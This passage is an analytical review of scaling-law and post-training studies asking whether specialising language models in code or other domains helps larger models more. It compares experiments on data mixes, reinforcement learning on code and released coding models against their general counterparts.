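In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) set out to test directly whether the benefit of specialisation depends on model size, though in subjects other than code. They expected specialisation to matter less in larger models, because these have room for both general and specialised knowledge.

The experiments started from four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, one copy trained on 58 billion tokens of general Portuguese web pages. Three other copies each trained on 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting pages that an automatic classifier had picked from the same collection. All 16 models trained for the same number of steps, so training covered the general dataset once and each specialised dataset seven times.

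Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions from recent Brazilian professional exams. They scored each question by perplexity, which here is one divided by the probability the model gave the correct letter, so lower is better. For each model, they used the point in training at which its average score on the exam was best.

The specialised models beat the general ones at every size in all three subjects. In law, at 1.5 billion parameters, the general model used 1.6 times as much compute to reach its best score as the specialised model used to reach its own. At 14 billion parameters, it used 4.3 times as much. Malaquias Junior and colleagues concluded that larger models specialise more efficiently, the opposite of what they had expected.

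Measured by the score itself, however, the specialised model's lead showed no clear trend with size in law. The lead seemed to grow with size in medicine and accounting, but the web collection contained few good pages on those subjects, so the researchers had to accept pages that the classifier rated as barely relevant. They suspect that better data would have removed the trend.

The rise from 1.6 to 4.3 also comes almost entirely from the specialised models. The published figures imply that the general models reached their best scores after about 54 billion tokens at both the smallest and largest sizes, close to the end of training. The legal model reached its best score after 33.6 billion tokens (four passes through the legal pages) at the smallest size and 12.6 billion (one and a half passes) at the largest.

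The larger model may have peaked so early because it learned more from each page, which would be an advantage of size. Or it may have exhausted a small dataset sooner and then started to memorise it, in which case the early peak would be a sign of too little data. All four sizes also used the same learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters, and a rate that suits one size may not suit another.

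*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of repeating training text in over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as new text, but after about 40 passes more repetition was worthless. In the paper's fit, surplus parameters lost their value even faster than repeated text. With 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than under the usual rule did better for the same compute. A developer with a limited amount of specialised text may therefore gain little from a much larger model.

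The figure of 4.3 compares the compute each model needed to reach its own best score. Those scores differ, so the figure also isn't a compute multiplier. The general models never matched the specialised ones, so the true multiplier in law is above 1.6 for the smallest model and above 4.3 for the largest. Because these are only lower limits, they can't show whether the multiplier rises with model size.

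The experiment is a poor guide to code for several reasons. Professional exams mostly test knowledge, and Roberts and colleagues found that factual knowledge benefits more from extra parameters than code does. The researchers chose Portuguese because existing training data contains little of it, so the base models probably had a lot left to learn, whereas general models already see a substantial amount of code in pre-training. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than writing a program that works.

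At the larger sizes, the legal models forgot less of their earlier knowledge than the general Portuguese models did, as measured by exams in English. Malaquias Junior and colleagues think this happened because the legal models reached their best scores after fewer training steps. If the same holds for code, a large model could specialise while keeping more of the general knowledge that software work needs.

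### Adding prose to a coding model

Developers can also set the share of code from the start of training. Luo and colleagues compared models trained only on code with models trained on 70% and 30% code. They matched the runs by code tokens alone, so each mixed-data model was trained on as much code as the pure-code model it was compared with, plus a good deal of prose.

At 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gave the lowest loss for every amount of code. Adding prose raised the loss even though it also meant more training compute. With the same amount of code, a model trained on a mix of 70% code processes about 1.4 times as many tokens as a pure-code model, and one trained on 30% code processes about 3.3 times as many.

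The fitted curves predict that very small models trained on little code do better with the mixes. At 31.6 million parameters, the 70% mix stays ahead until the model has been trained on nearly 300 code tokens per parameter. At 173 million parameters, the advantage almost disappears. Luo and colleagues suggest that prose gives a small model useful general knowledge when it has too little code to learn from, but hinders a larger model that can learn well from the code itself.

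If this is right, full specialisation harms the smallest models and helps the larger ones. No change of units can remove such a reversal, so this would be the clearest interaction in any of these experiments. But the smallest model that Luo and colleagues trained had about 200 million parameters. Both sizes at which the mixes do well are smaller than that, so the reversal comes from extending the fitted curves beyond the data. Among the sizes they trained, the fits support only the weaker conclusion that the mixes improve more slowly than pure code as models and datasets grow.

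This experiment also compares pure code with mixes that still contain a lot of code. Developers of general models face a different choice, such as whether to raise the share of code from 20% to 40%. The experiment measured success by how well the models predicted code from one company's codebase. A coding assistant also has to understand requests written in English, and training on prose is likely to be more useful for that.

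### Raising the share of code

Roberts and colleagues tested shares closer to that choice. Their standard training text was 20% code. They varied this share from 11% to 84% and trained 16 models on each mix with a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations.

Roberts and colleagues used nine compute budgets spanning a factor of 500, so each was on average about 2.2 times the previous one. At the smallest budget, adding more code to the training mix lowered the loss on coding datasets by more than moving up to the next budget with the standard mix. Heavy specialisation was therefore worth roughly a doubling of compute or more. They did not vary the mix at larger budgets, so they could not tell whether this multiplier changes as compute increases.

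The best model size for code also rose with the share of code in the training data. Near the old best size, then, extra code helped slightly larger models more than slightly smaller ones. The additive formula predicts this without any special ability in larger models, so the result does not by itself establish the interaction claim. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens and therefore on less code. A higher share of code makes up for that shortage, so it becomes better to use more of the budget for parameters.

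A rough estimate of this effect assumes that only the code in the mix helps with coding. The additive formula then makes the best model size proportional to r^(b/(a+b)), where r is the share of code. With the exponents that Luo and colleagues found for code, going from 11% to 84% code would roughly double the best size. A developer who planned to specialise heavily would therefore do better with a larger model for the same budget, even though the compute multiplier from specialisation may not grow with the budget.

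### Does code make further training more valuable?

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) examines whether different kinds of training data interact. It fits scaling laws to 52 open-weight models with documented training mixes and 70 million to 20 billion parameters. Its formula, unlike the usual ones, lets the mix change the exponent on data, so a better mix can make the loss fall faster as training continues.

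The data mix made a large difference to scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Size and total tokens alone explained 41% of the variation in scores between models left out of the fit, and adding the mix raised this to 92%. In one group of models, the exponent on data was 0.45 with the full mix and 0.18 with the code removed. Ten times the training data therefore divides the data penalty by about 2.8 with code in the mix and by about 1.5 without it.

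This is an interaction, because the advantage of including code grows as training gets longer. It could make the compute multiplier rise with model size, if size is measured by training compute. However, the formula doesn't let the mix change the effect of parameters, so it can't be used to tell whether a model with more parameters gains more from the same code. The comparison is also between some code and none, while the usual question is about adding code to a mix that already contains some. Hamidieh and colleagues caution that their estimates from existing models are associations, not evidence of causation.

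To test their predictions, they trained new models at two sizes, using two data mixes at each size. One mix gave equal weight to every type of text, and the other concentrated on the types that the formula predicted would help most with HumanEval, mainly mathematics and code. Comparing these four models tests the interaction claim. The scores are in bits per byte, a form of loss measured on the correct solutions.

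| | Balanced mix | Mix chosen for coding | Absolute fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens | 1.268 | 1.110 | 0.158 | 12% |
| 150 million parameters, 5 billion tokens | 0.868 | 0.721 | 0.147 | 17% |

The larger model gained slightly less in absolute terms but more in percentage terms, so whether specialisation helped it more depends on how the gain is measured. Expressing the gains as compute multipliers should help, but this requires assuming how the balanced models' loss falls between and beyond the two compute levels tested. The larger runs used about 8.3 times as much compute as the smaller ones. If the loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the chosen mix is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.3 for the small model and 2.2 for the large one. If the logarithm of the loss falls in a straight line instead,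 the factors are about 2.1 and 2.8.

The second assumption is more realistic, because loss curves usually flatten, and it favours a rising multiplier. But the small model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on only 33, so the larger model was shorter of data and could be expected to benefit more from a better data mix.

The other tests suggest that such comparisons can vary widely. For grade-school mathematics, Hamidieh and colleagues chose a separate mix, which beat the balanced mix by 2% at the smaller size and 15% at the larger one. But at the larger size, even the mix they expected to do worst beat the balanced mix by 3%.

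## Reinforcement learning on code: does a stronger base model gain more?

The experiments discussed so far trained models to predict text. Developers of coding models now add reinforcement learning, which could help larger models more because they solve more of the training problems from the start. In mathematics, larger models seem to gain more from the same reinforcement learning, although the size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers measure it. For code, the most detailed comparison of two model sizes used different training for each, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

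### How a model learns from running its programs

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a typical set-up at the chip company NVIDIA. At each training step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 64 contest problems. Software compiles the 1,024 programs and runs them on tests. A program that earns full marks gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0.

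The training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The procedure then makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. It also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, which gives a rare success more weight.

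Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can test a program by running it, without a human grader. The model doesn't need a worked solution either, so it can in principle find better methods than those in its training data.

Good tests are scarcer than problems, though. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems but initially identified only 4,000 with tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning. After they removed slow ones and set some aside for validation, 2,847 remained for training. The feedback also contains little information, because a single pass or fail can follow as many as 255,000 tokens of reasoning and code and doesn't show which step went wrong.

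### Problems that teach nothing

When all 16 attempts fail, every attempt equals the average, so the procedure has nothing to strengthen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)^16

This is 1.6% for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time and 56% for one that succeeds 5% of the time. If every training problem were this hard, the stronger model would learn from more than half of them and the weaker model from about one in 63. The same training could then greatly improve the stronger model and leave the weaker one almost unchanged, which would be a strong positive interaction between base strength and specialisation.

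However, a model also learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts pass. A model that succeeds 95% of the time gets both passes and failures on only 56% of problems, and at 99.9% this falls back to 1.6%. As a model gets stronger, it can therefore start learning from some harder problems but stops learning from some easier ones. Whether it learns more overall depends on which problems its developer has collected.

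The threshold is sharp only if nearly all the problems are far too hard for the weaker model and it gets few attempts at each. Adding easier problems removes the threshold, because the model can start with those and improve until it occasionally solves the harder ones. Worked examples can also remove it, as Beren argued. Extra attempts can too, since 1,000 tries raise the weaker model's chance of at least one success to 63%.

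A small model also uses less compute per attempt, so one with a fiftieth of the parameters can make about 50 times as many attempts with the same compute. In the example above, it would find as many successes per unit of compute as the stronger model. A small model would be at a disadvantage only if its success rate fell by a larger factor than its parameter count.

### Does the training add anything new?

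Base strength could also matter if reinforcement learning mainly makes a model use its existing methods more often. A model with more methods to choose from would then have more to gain.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest falls on coding questions. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the 16 answers from before training to the same question. Those approaches may not have been new to the model, since 16 answers can easily miss a method it uses once in a hundred attempts.

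The trained models usually did better than the base model on the first attempt, but narrowing meant they solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, was an exception. Training on mathematics raised first-attempt success there from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A model that rarely solves a task may therefore still improve at it if it can learn something useful from other problems.

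The abilities that training can build on depend on more than the base model's size. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to a 12-billion-parameter model from another family, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is an early comparison of specialised and general training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. It then trained o1 further, with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, to produce o1-ioi, a system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. A later model, o3, had still more reinforcement learning but no selection method designed for contests.

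The first column of results gives ratings on CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The other two give olympiad points out of 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | CodeForces rating | Olympiad, 50 submissions per problem | Olympiad, 10,000 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | | |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | | 362 |
| o1-ioi with hand-designed selection | 2214 | 213 | |
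| o3 | 2724 | 396 | |

Most of the specialised system o1-ioi's advantage over o1 on CodeForces came from choosing among many candidate programs, which added 407 rating points. Extra training on code added 134. In the olympiad, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the system scored 362 without any selection, so its candidates included much better programs than the ones it submitted under the limit of 50.

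For o3, OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. The model had learned to do some of the selection itself, often by writing a simple but slow program and checking its faster solution against that program's output.

o3 may well have had more coding practice than o1-ioi, so its better results don't show that general scale beats specialisation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. OpenAI attributes o3's improvement on CodeForces to further reinforcement learning, but hasn't disclosed how much of that training was on code.

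The comparison shows that a model can learn to do what engineers had previously built by hand. It doesn't show whether a stronger base model gains more from extra training, because testing that would require a version of o3 with the same extra training as o1-ioi. OpenAI also didn't disclose the models' sizes.

### Two Nemotron models

Ficek and colleagues came closer to the four-model comparison by training two sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron model to specialise in contest programming. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they take less computation to run than their full size suggests.

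| | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 550 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 3 billion | 55 billion |
| Worked examples | 1.2 million, seen three times | 478,000, seen once |
| Reinforcement learning on code | Yes | No |

Nano was trained on about 7.5 times as many worked examples as Ultra, counting repeats. Ultra still received about 2.4 times as much compute in this stage because it is larger, assuming the examples were equally long. This stage of Ultra's training started from a checkpoint that had already had general reinforcement learning. The "before" scores for Ultra below come from the released general model, not from that checkpoint.

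The scores are for single attempts at problems from the 2025 olympiad, the 2025 world finals of the university contest ICPC, and the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro.

| Test | Nano before | Nano after worked examples | Nano after reinforcement learning | Ultra before | Ultra after worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | 21.7% | 46.7% | 48.5% | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| ICPC 2025 | 16.9% | 47.3% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 57.4% |
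| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.5% |

The smaller model, Nano, gained far more than Ultra from the worked-examples stage. Nano's scores rose by 25 to 53 percentage points, while Ultra's rose by 2 to 5. Nano also gained more in log-odds, improving by 2.4 units on LiveCodeBench Pro compared with 0.1 for Ultra. After specialisation, Nano beat the general version of Ultra on the olympiad and came close on the other two tests, with about an eighteenth of the active parameters.

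The choice of teacher explains part of this difference. Both models learned from solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3% on the olympiad and 69.5% on LiveCodeBench Pro. Ultra already beat its teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro, so it had less to learn from imitation. When Ficek and colleagues switched to a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, Ultra reached 59.4% on the olympiad, a gain of about 14 points instead of 5. They didn't train Nano with GLM-5.2, so the two sizes can be compared only with the weaker teacher.

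Reinforcement learning then added 1.8, 3.7 and 0.9 points to Nano's three scores. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gains were limited because few problems still gave a mixture of passes and failures, and because one reward at the end of a very long answer is a weak signal. They didn't run this stage on Ultra because it would have cost too much, so their results can't show whether a larger model gains more from it.

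They did vary the strength of the starting point within Nano. Thirty steps of reinforcement learning raised the olympiad score of the original model from 21.7% to 24.9%, and that of the model already trained on worked examples from 46.7% to 48.7%. The much stronger starting point gained slightly less, 2.0 points compared with 3.2. This directly tests the idea that base strength multiplies the gain, and the result goes against it, although it comes from only one model and one short run.

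### Repeated attempts at test time

The larger model, Ultra, did benefit more from repeated attempts on the olympiad. Ficek and colleagues used a method that generates up to 200 programs per problem in each round, submits ten varied ones and gives the model their scores before the next round. Over five rounds, Ultra rose from 344 to 502 points, overtaking Nano, which rose from 361 to 468.

Part of Ultra's advantage came from the variety of its programs. It led Nano by about 13 points on single attempts, but by 44 with 200 parallel attempts. Ultra's greater variety could be an effect of its size or of the different training, because Nano had just been through reinforcement learning on code, which can narrow the range of a model's solutions. On the ICPC problems, Ultra's lead did not grow over the rounds, as Nano went from 8.6 problems solved to 9.4 and Ultra from 9.0 to 9.6.

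Ficek and colleagues chose Ultra for the 2026 olympiad, which their system attempted unofficially while the contest was running. The system scored 535 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498. To produce more programs in the time available, they ran the model at lower numerical precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The 2026 result came from a large specialised model making a great many attempts on up to 760 processors, so it can't be credited to either size or training alone.

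### The same training at seven sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and ran each configuration three times. Their measure of loss is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong. They fitted

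ln L = −k(N) × ln C + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and E(N) sets the level of the line for each model size. The exponent k(N) sets how fast failures fall as compute grows. It rises with model size towards a maximum, K, and reaches K/2 at N₀ parameters.

One fit for the base models gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The next table combines this fit with the models' final scores to estimate the effect of the last tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

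| Parameters | Score with a tenth of the compute | Final score | Share of failures removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.9% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.18 |
| 1.5 billion | 8.7% | 11.6% | 3% | 0.32 |
| 7 billion | 26.2% | 33.8% | 10% | 0.36 |
| 32 billion | 42.6% | 54.0% | 20% | 0.46 |
| 72 billion | 48.9% | 60.7% | 23% | 0.48 |

This is the clearest evidence so far for an interaction between size and specialisation, but how strong it looks depends on how gains are measured. From 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the share of failures removed grows more than sevenfold, while the gain in log-odds grows by only 50%. Much of what Tan and colleagues call higher learning efficiency therefore comes from using the first measure.

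The smallest model gained much less than the others on both measures. The exploration barrier that Beren describes would produce this result, but Tan and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

The advantage of size also levels off. By 72 billion parameters, the fitted exponent has reached 85% of its maximum. Even an infinitely large model would remove only 27% of its failures with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 23% at 72 billion. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest one for the same total compute, because each of its training steps used less.

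The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though with a lower maximum. According to the fits for models already trained to follow instructions, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of failures in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This difference is larger than the one between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, where the figure rises from 17% to 21%. What a model learned in pre-training evidently affects its later gains in ways that parameter count only partly captures.

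Computers can check answers in both mathematics and code, so the study makes it plausible that stronger base models also gain more from reinforcement learning on code. It did not measure this, however, and the gains in mathematics barely carried over to code, with HumanEval scores hardly changing at any model size.

Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training fixed, repeating each problem up to 25 times did no clear harm, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting. This may apply to code, where problems with reliable tests are scarce. A shortage of specialised text may hold larger models back in continued pre-training, but reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable to a shortage of data because the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem.

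### How the gains level off

Because success rates must level off eventually, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve for the success rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best training method, the model has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid.

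Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 processor-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well and put the performance ceiling at 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%, although the model's actual performance was flattening near 65%.

Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 17 billion active parameters. It had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The higher ceiling may simply reflect a higher starting point. The gain from training is the ceiling minus the starting point (A − R₀), so a higher ceiling alone doesn't show that large models gain more, though results like this are often behind that belief. The one-sixth figure also excludes the compute used to pre-train the larger model.

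The ceiling also depends on the training method, not just on model size. In an early version of the method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Dropping problems whose attempts all passed or all failed also raised it, as did retiring problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of attempts. Gains from a better training method can therefore be mistaken for gains from a larger model.

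Tan and colleagues estimated the maximum possible gain for each model size by fitting a similar S-shaped curve to the first 30% of training. The failure rate could fall by at most 7 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, 19 with 7 billion, 25 with 14 billion, 33 with 32 billion and 31 with 72 billion. The gain rises steeply with size and then levels off, which agrees with their simpler formula. They present these estimates as provisional, and measuring in percentage points again exaggerates the difference between the small models and those with failure rates near 50%.

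Results from other kinds of reinforcement learning are a reason to be cautious about extending such curves. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to play two video games. The best network size generally grew with compute, but in one game it shrank over part of the range. They argue that some reinforcement-learning tasks may have no scaling law at all. Average game scores extrapolated poorly, but a rating based on which of two players did better was more predictable.

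Predictions of language models' performance look less reliable for code than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on both subjects together and found smooth, predictable curves for each on held-out problems of the same kind as those in training. Cheng and colleagues predicted scores on separate benchmarks, which is a harder test. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps of their 14-billion-parameter model and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less stable.

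They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale. The curve and the line were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so a developer could not have told from those steps whether scores would level off. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while average scores for the model trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

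## Released coding models compared with general ones

Released models are far larger than most of the models in the training experiments, and developers often publish a coding model's scores next to those of a general one. When both were built from the same base at about the same time, the difference between their scores is a rough estimate of what specialisation added. The gains vary widely from test to test, and the two largest coding gains are on tests that the developers wrote themselves. A single pair provides only half of the four-model comparison, so it can't show whether a larger model would have gained more.

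### OpenAI's Codex line

In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of its general model GPT-5 trained further for agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work through a software task in many steps. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) lists training tasks such as building whole projects, debugging, reviewing code and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). OpenAI advised customers to use the model only for coding in its Codex product or similar software.

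GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 72.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation*. With only 500 tasks in the test, a gap that small could be due to chance. On OpenAI's own refactoring test, GPT-5-Codex scored 51.3% and GPT-5 scored 33.9%. That gap is much larger, at 0.72 in log-odds compared with 0.09 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had trained GPT-5-Codex on large refactors, among other tasks.

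Even the direction of the small gap depends on which figures are compared. OpenAI had previously reported results on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, because the rest would not run on its systems. GPT-5 scored 74.9% at launch, which would put it slightly ahead of the specialised model.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) compares the new model only with an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex, so it doesn't show how coding models differ from general ones. The earlier model also ran at a lower reasoning setting. The new model's 5.3-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, therefore combines the effects of better training and more computation per answer.

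GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, allows a cleaner comparison with its general counterpart, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes it as GPT-5.2 further optimised for agentic coding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports scores for both models at the same reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software changes in four languages) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
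| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Cybersecurity exercises | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

Coding specialisation raised GPT-5.2's benchmark scores by at most 1.8 points. The 0.8-point gain on SWE-bench Pro is well within sampling error for a test with 731 public tasks.

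GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability, did much better, but the table doesn't include a general-purpose counterpart. OpenAI built it to combine the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. Its largest gain was in operating a desktop computer, so the improvement was not specific to code.

### Qwen's coding model and its general sibling

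OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of these models or how much code they trained on. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba discloses more. Its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next and its general model Qwen3-Next share a pre-trained base with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token.

The Qwen Team specialised Qwen3-Coder-Next by first continuing its pre-training on trillions of tokens, about 600 billion of them from whole code repositories (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). The team then fine-tuned the model on worked examples and made four expert versions of it, for web development, use in coding products, self-contained programming questions and software engineering in large codebases. Finally, it trained a single model to reproduce the skills of all four.

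| Test | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (short functions) | 89.0 | 86.6 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 51.8 | 58.9 | +7.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 52.9 | 66.2 | +13.3 |
| FullStackBench, English (full-stack development) | 62.3 | 60.6 | −1.7 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 66.6 | 63.6 | −3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 80.9 | 80.5 | −0.4 |
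| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 69.6 | 83.1 | +13.4 |
| HMMT February 2025 (contest mathematics) | 54.3 | 70.2 | +15.9 |

The coding model is better than the general one at contest problems and editing code, but slightly worse at short functions, full-stack development and database queries. General knowledge barely changed. The biggest gains are in mathematics, which the Qwen Team takes as a sign that reasoning about code transfers to mathematical reasoning. Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer from mathematics to code. The coding model's extra training text also included pages from mathematics websites, so some of the mathematics gain may come directly from those pages. Either way, part of what looks like a coding gain may be a general improvement in reasoning.

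Specialisation may also reduce a model's factual knowledge, even about programming. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a set of factual questions about code, a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters scored 38.5, while its general counterpart scored 42.3. But three general versions of that size scored between 41.0 and 46.7, so the 3.8-point gap is no bigger than the differences that other changes in training produce.

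The Qwen Team left Qwen3-Next out of its agentic coding tests, although agentic coding was the main purpose of the extra training. It instead compared the coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, with much larger models from other developers. Using the SWE-Agent harness, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 (37 billion active parameters) and 73.2% for Kimi K2.5 (32 billion). The gaps were wider on SWE-bench Pro, where Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 42.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2 46.0% and Kimi K2.5 47.3%.

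The Qwen Team concludes that scaling up agentic training, rather than size alone, is a key driver of coding ability. The results suggest that this training can make up for much of a small model's lack of size. But the larger models may also have had plenty of coding training, and nobody has tested how much they would gain from Qwen's.

### Composer 2 and the model it came from

Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model from Kimi K2.5, a general open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pre-training the model on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks in the same harness that its customers use.

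| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The 25-point gain on CursorBench is the largest coding gain in any of these pairs. Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' work. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines on two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request is only 390 characters long. CursorBench is probably closer to ordinary software work than public tests are. It also closely resembles Composer 2's training, which used the same tools, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with Cursor's harness.

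Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, depends heavily on the baseline. The gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's own test of Kimi K2.5 and 0.7 points using Moonshot's figure. Cursor calls the two models' performance on this test similar.

A model with a trillion parameters can evidently still gain a lot from coding training on some tasks. This suggests that large general models haven't already learned nearly everything such training could teach them. The training also seems to do more than make the model choose its existing solutions more often. Cursor saw success improve across repeated attempts as well as on average, a pattern Cheng and colleagues mostly did not find.

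Cursor did not put a small general model through the same process, but it did pre-train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model further, using three different amounts of compute. Each version then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss on code earned higher rewards, so the two stages of specialisation build on each other, at least at that size. The report has no scores outside coding, so any loss of general ability is unknown.

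### Does the gap widen with size?

These pairs don't show whether larger coding-specialised models gain disproportionately at software tasks. Composer 2 has about ten times as many active parameters as Qwen3-Coder-Next, but the two had different amounts and kinds of training. No test that both models took also has scores for both of their general counterparts. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models in these pairs.

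Pooling models released at different times would be worse, because other changes between generations can outweigh both size and specialisation. Qwen's previous flagship coding model, with 480 billion parameters and 35 billion active, scored 44.9% on LiveCodeBench. The newer general model Qwen3-Next scored 51.8% with less than a tenth of the active parameters.

Comparing coding models of different sizes with each other shows only the effect of size. On *CodeSimpleQA*, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 32.5 and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 40.0. A proper test would add the general Qwen2.5 model at each size and run all four models in one harness. The comparison of the two Nemotron models is still the closest to such a test, and in it the smaller model gained more from worked examples.

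### Harnesses, effort and settings

Sibling models can also differ in how well they suit the harness. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI reports 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 75.1% for its general successor, GPT-5.4. Cursor ran the same models in its own harness and got the opposite order, with 64.8% for the coding model and 66.5% for the general one. Safety filters blocked three tasks for the coding model and five for GPT-5.4, and Cursor counted these as failures, so the blocked tasks don't explain GPT-5.4's lead.

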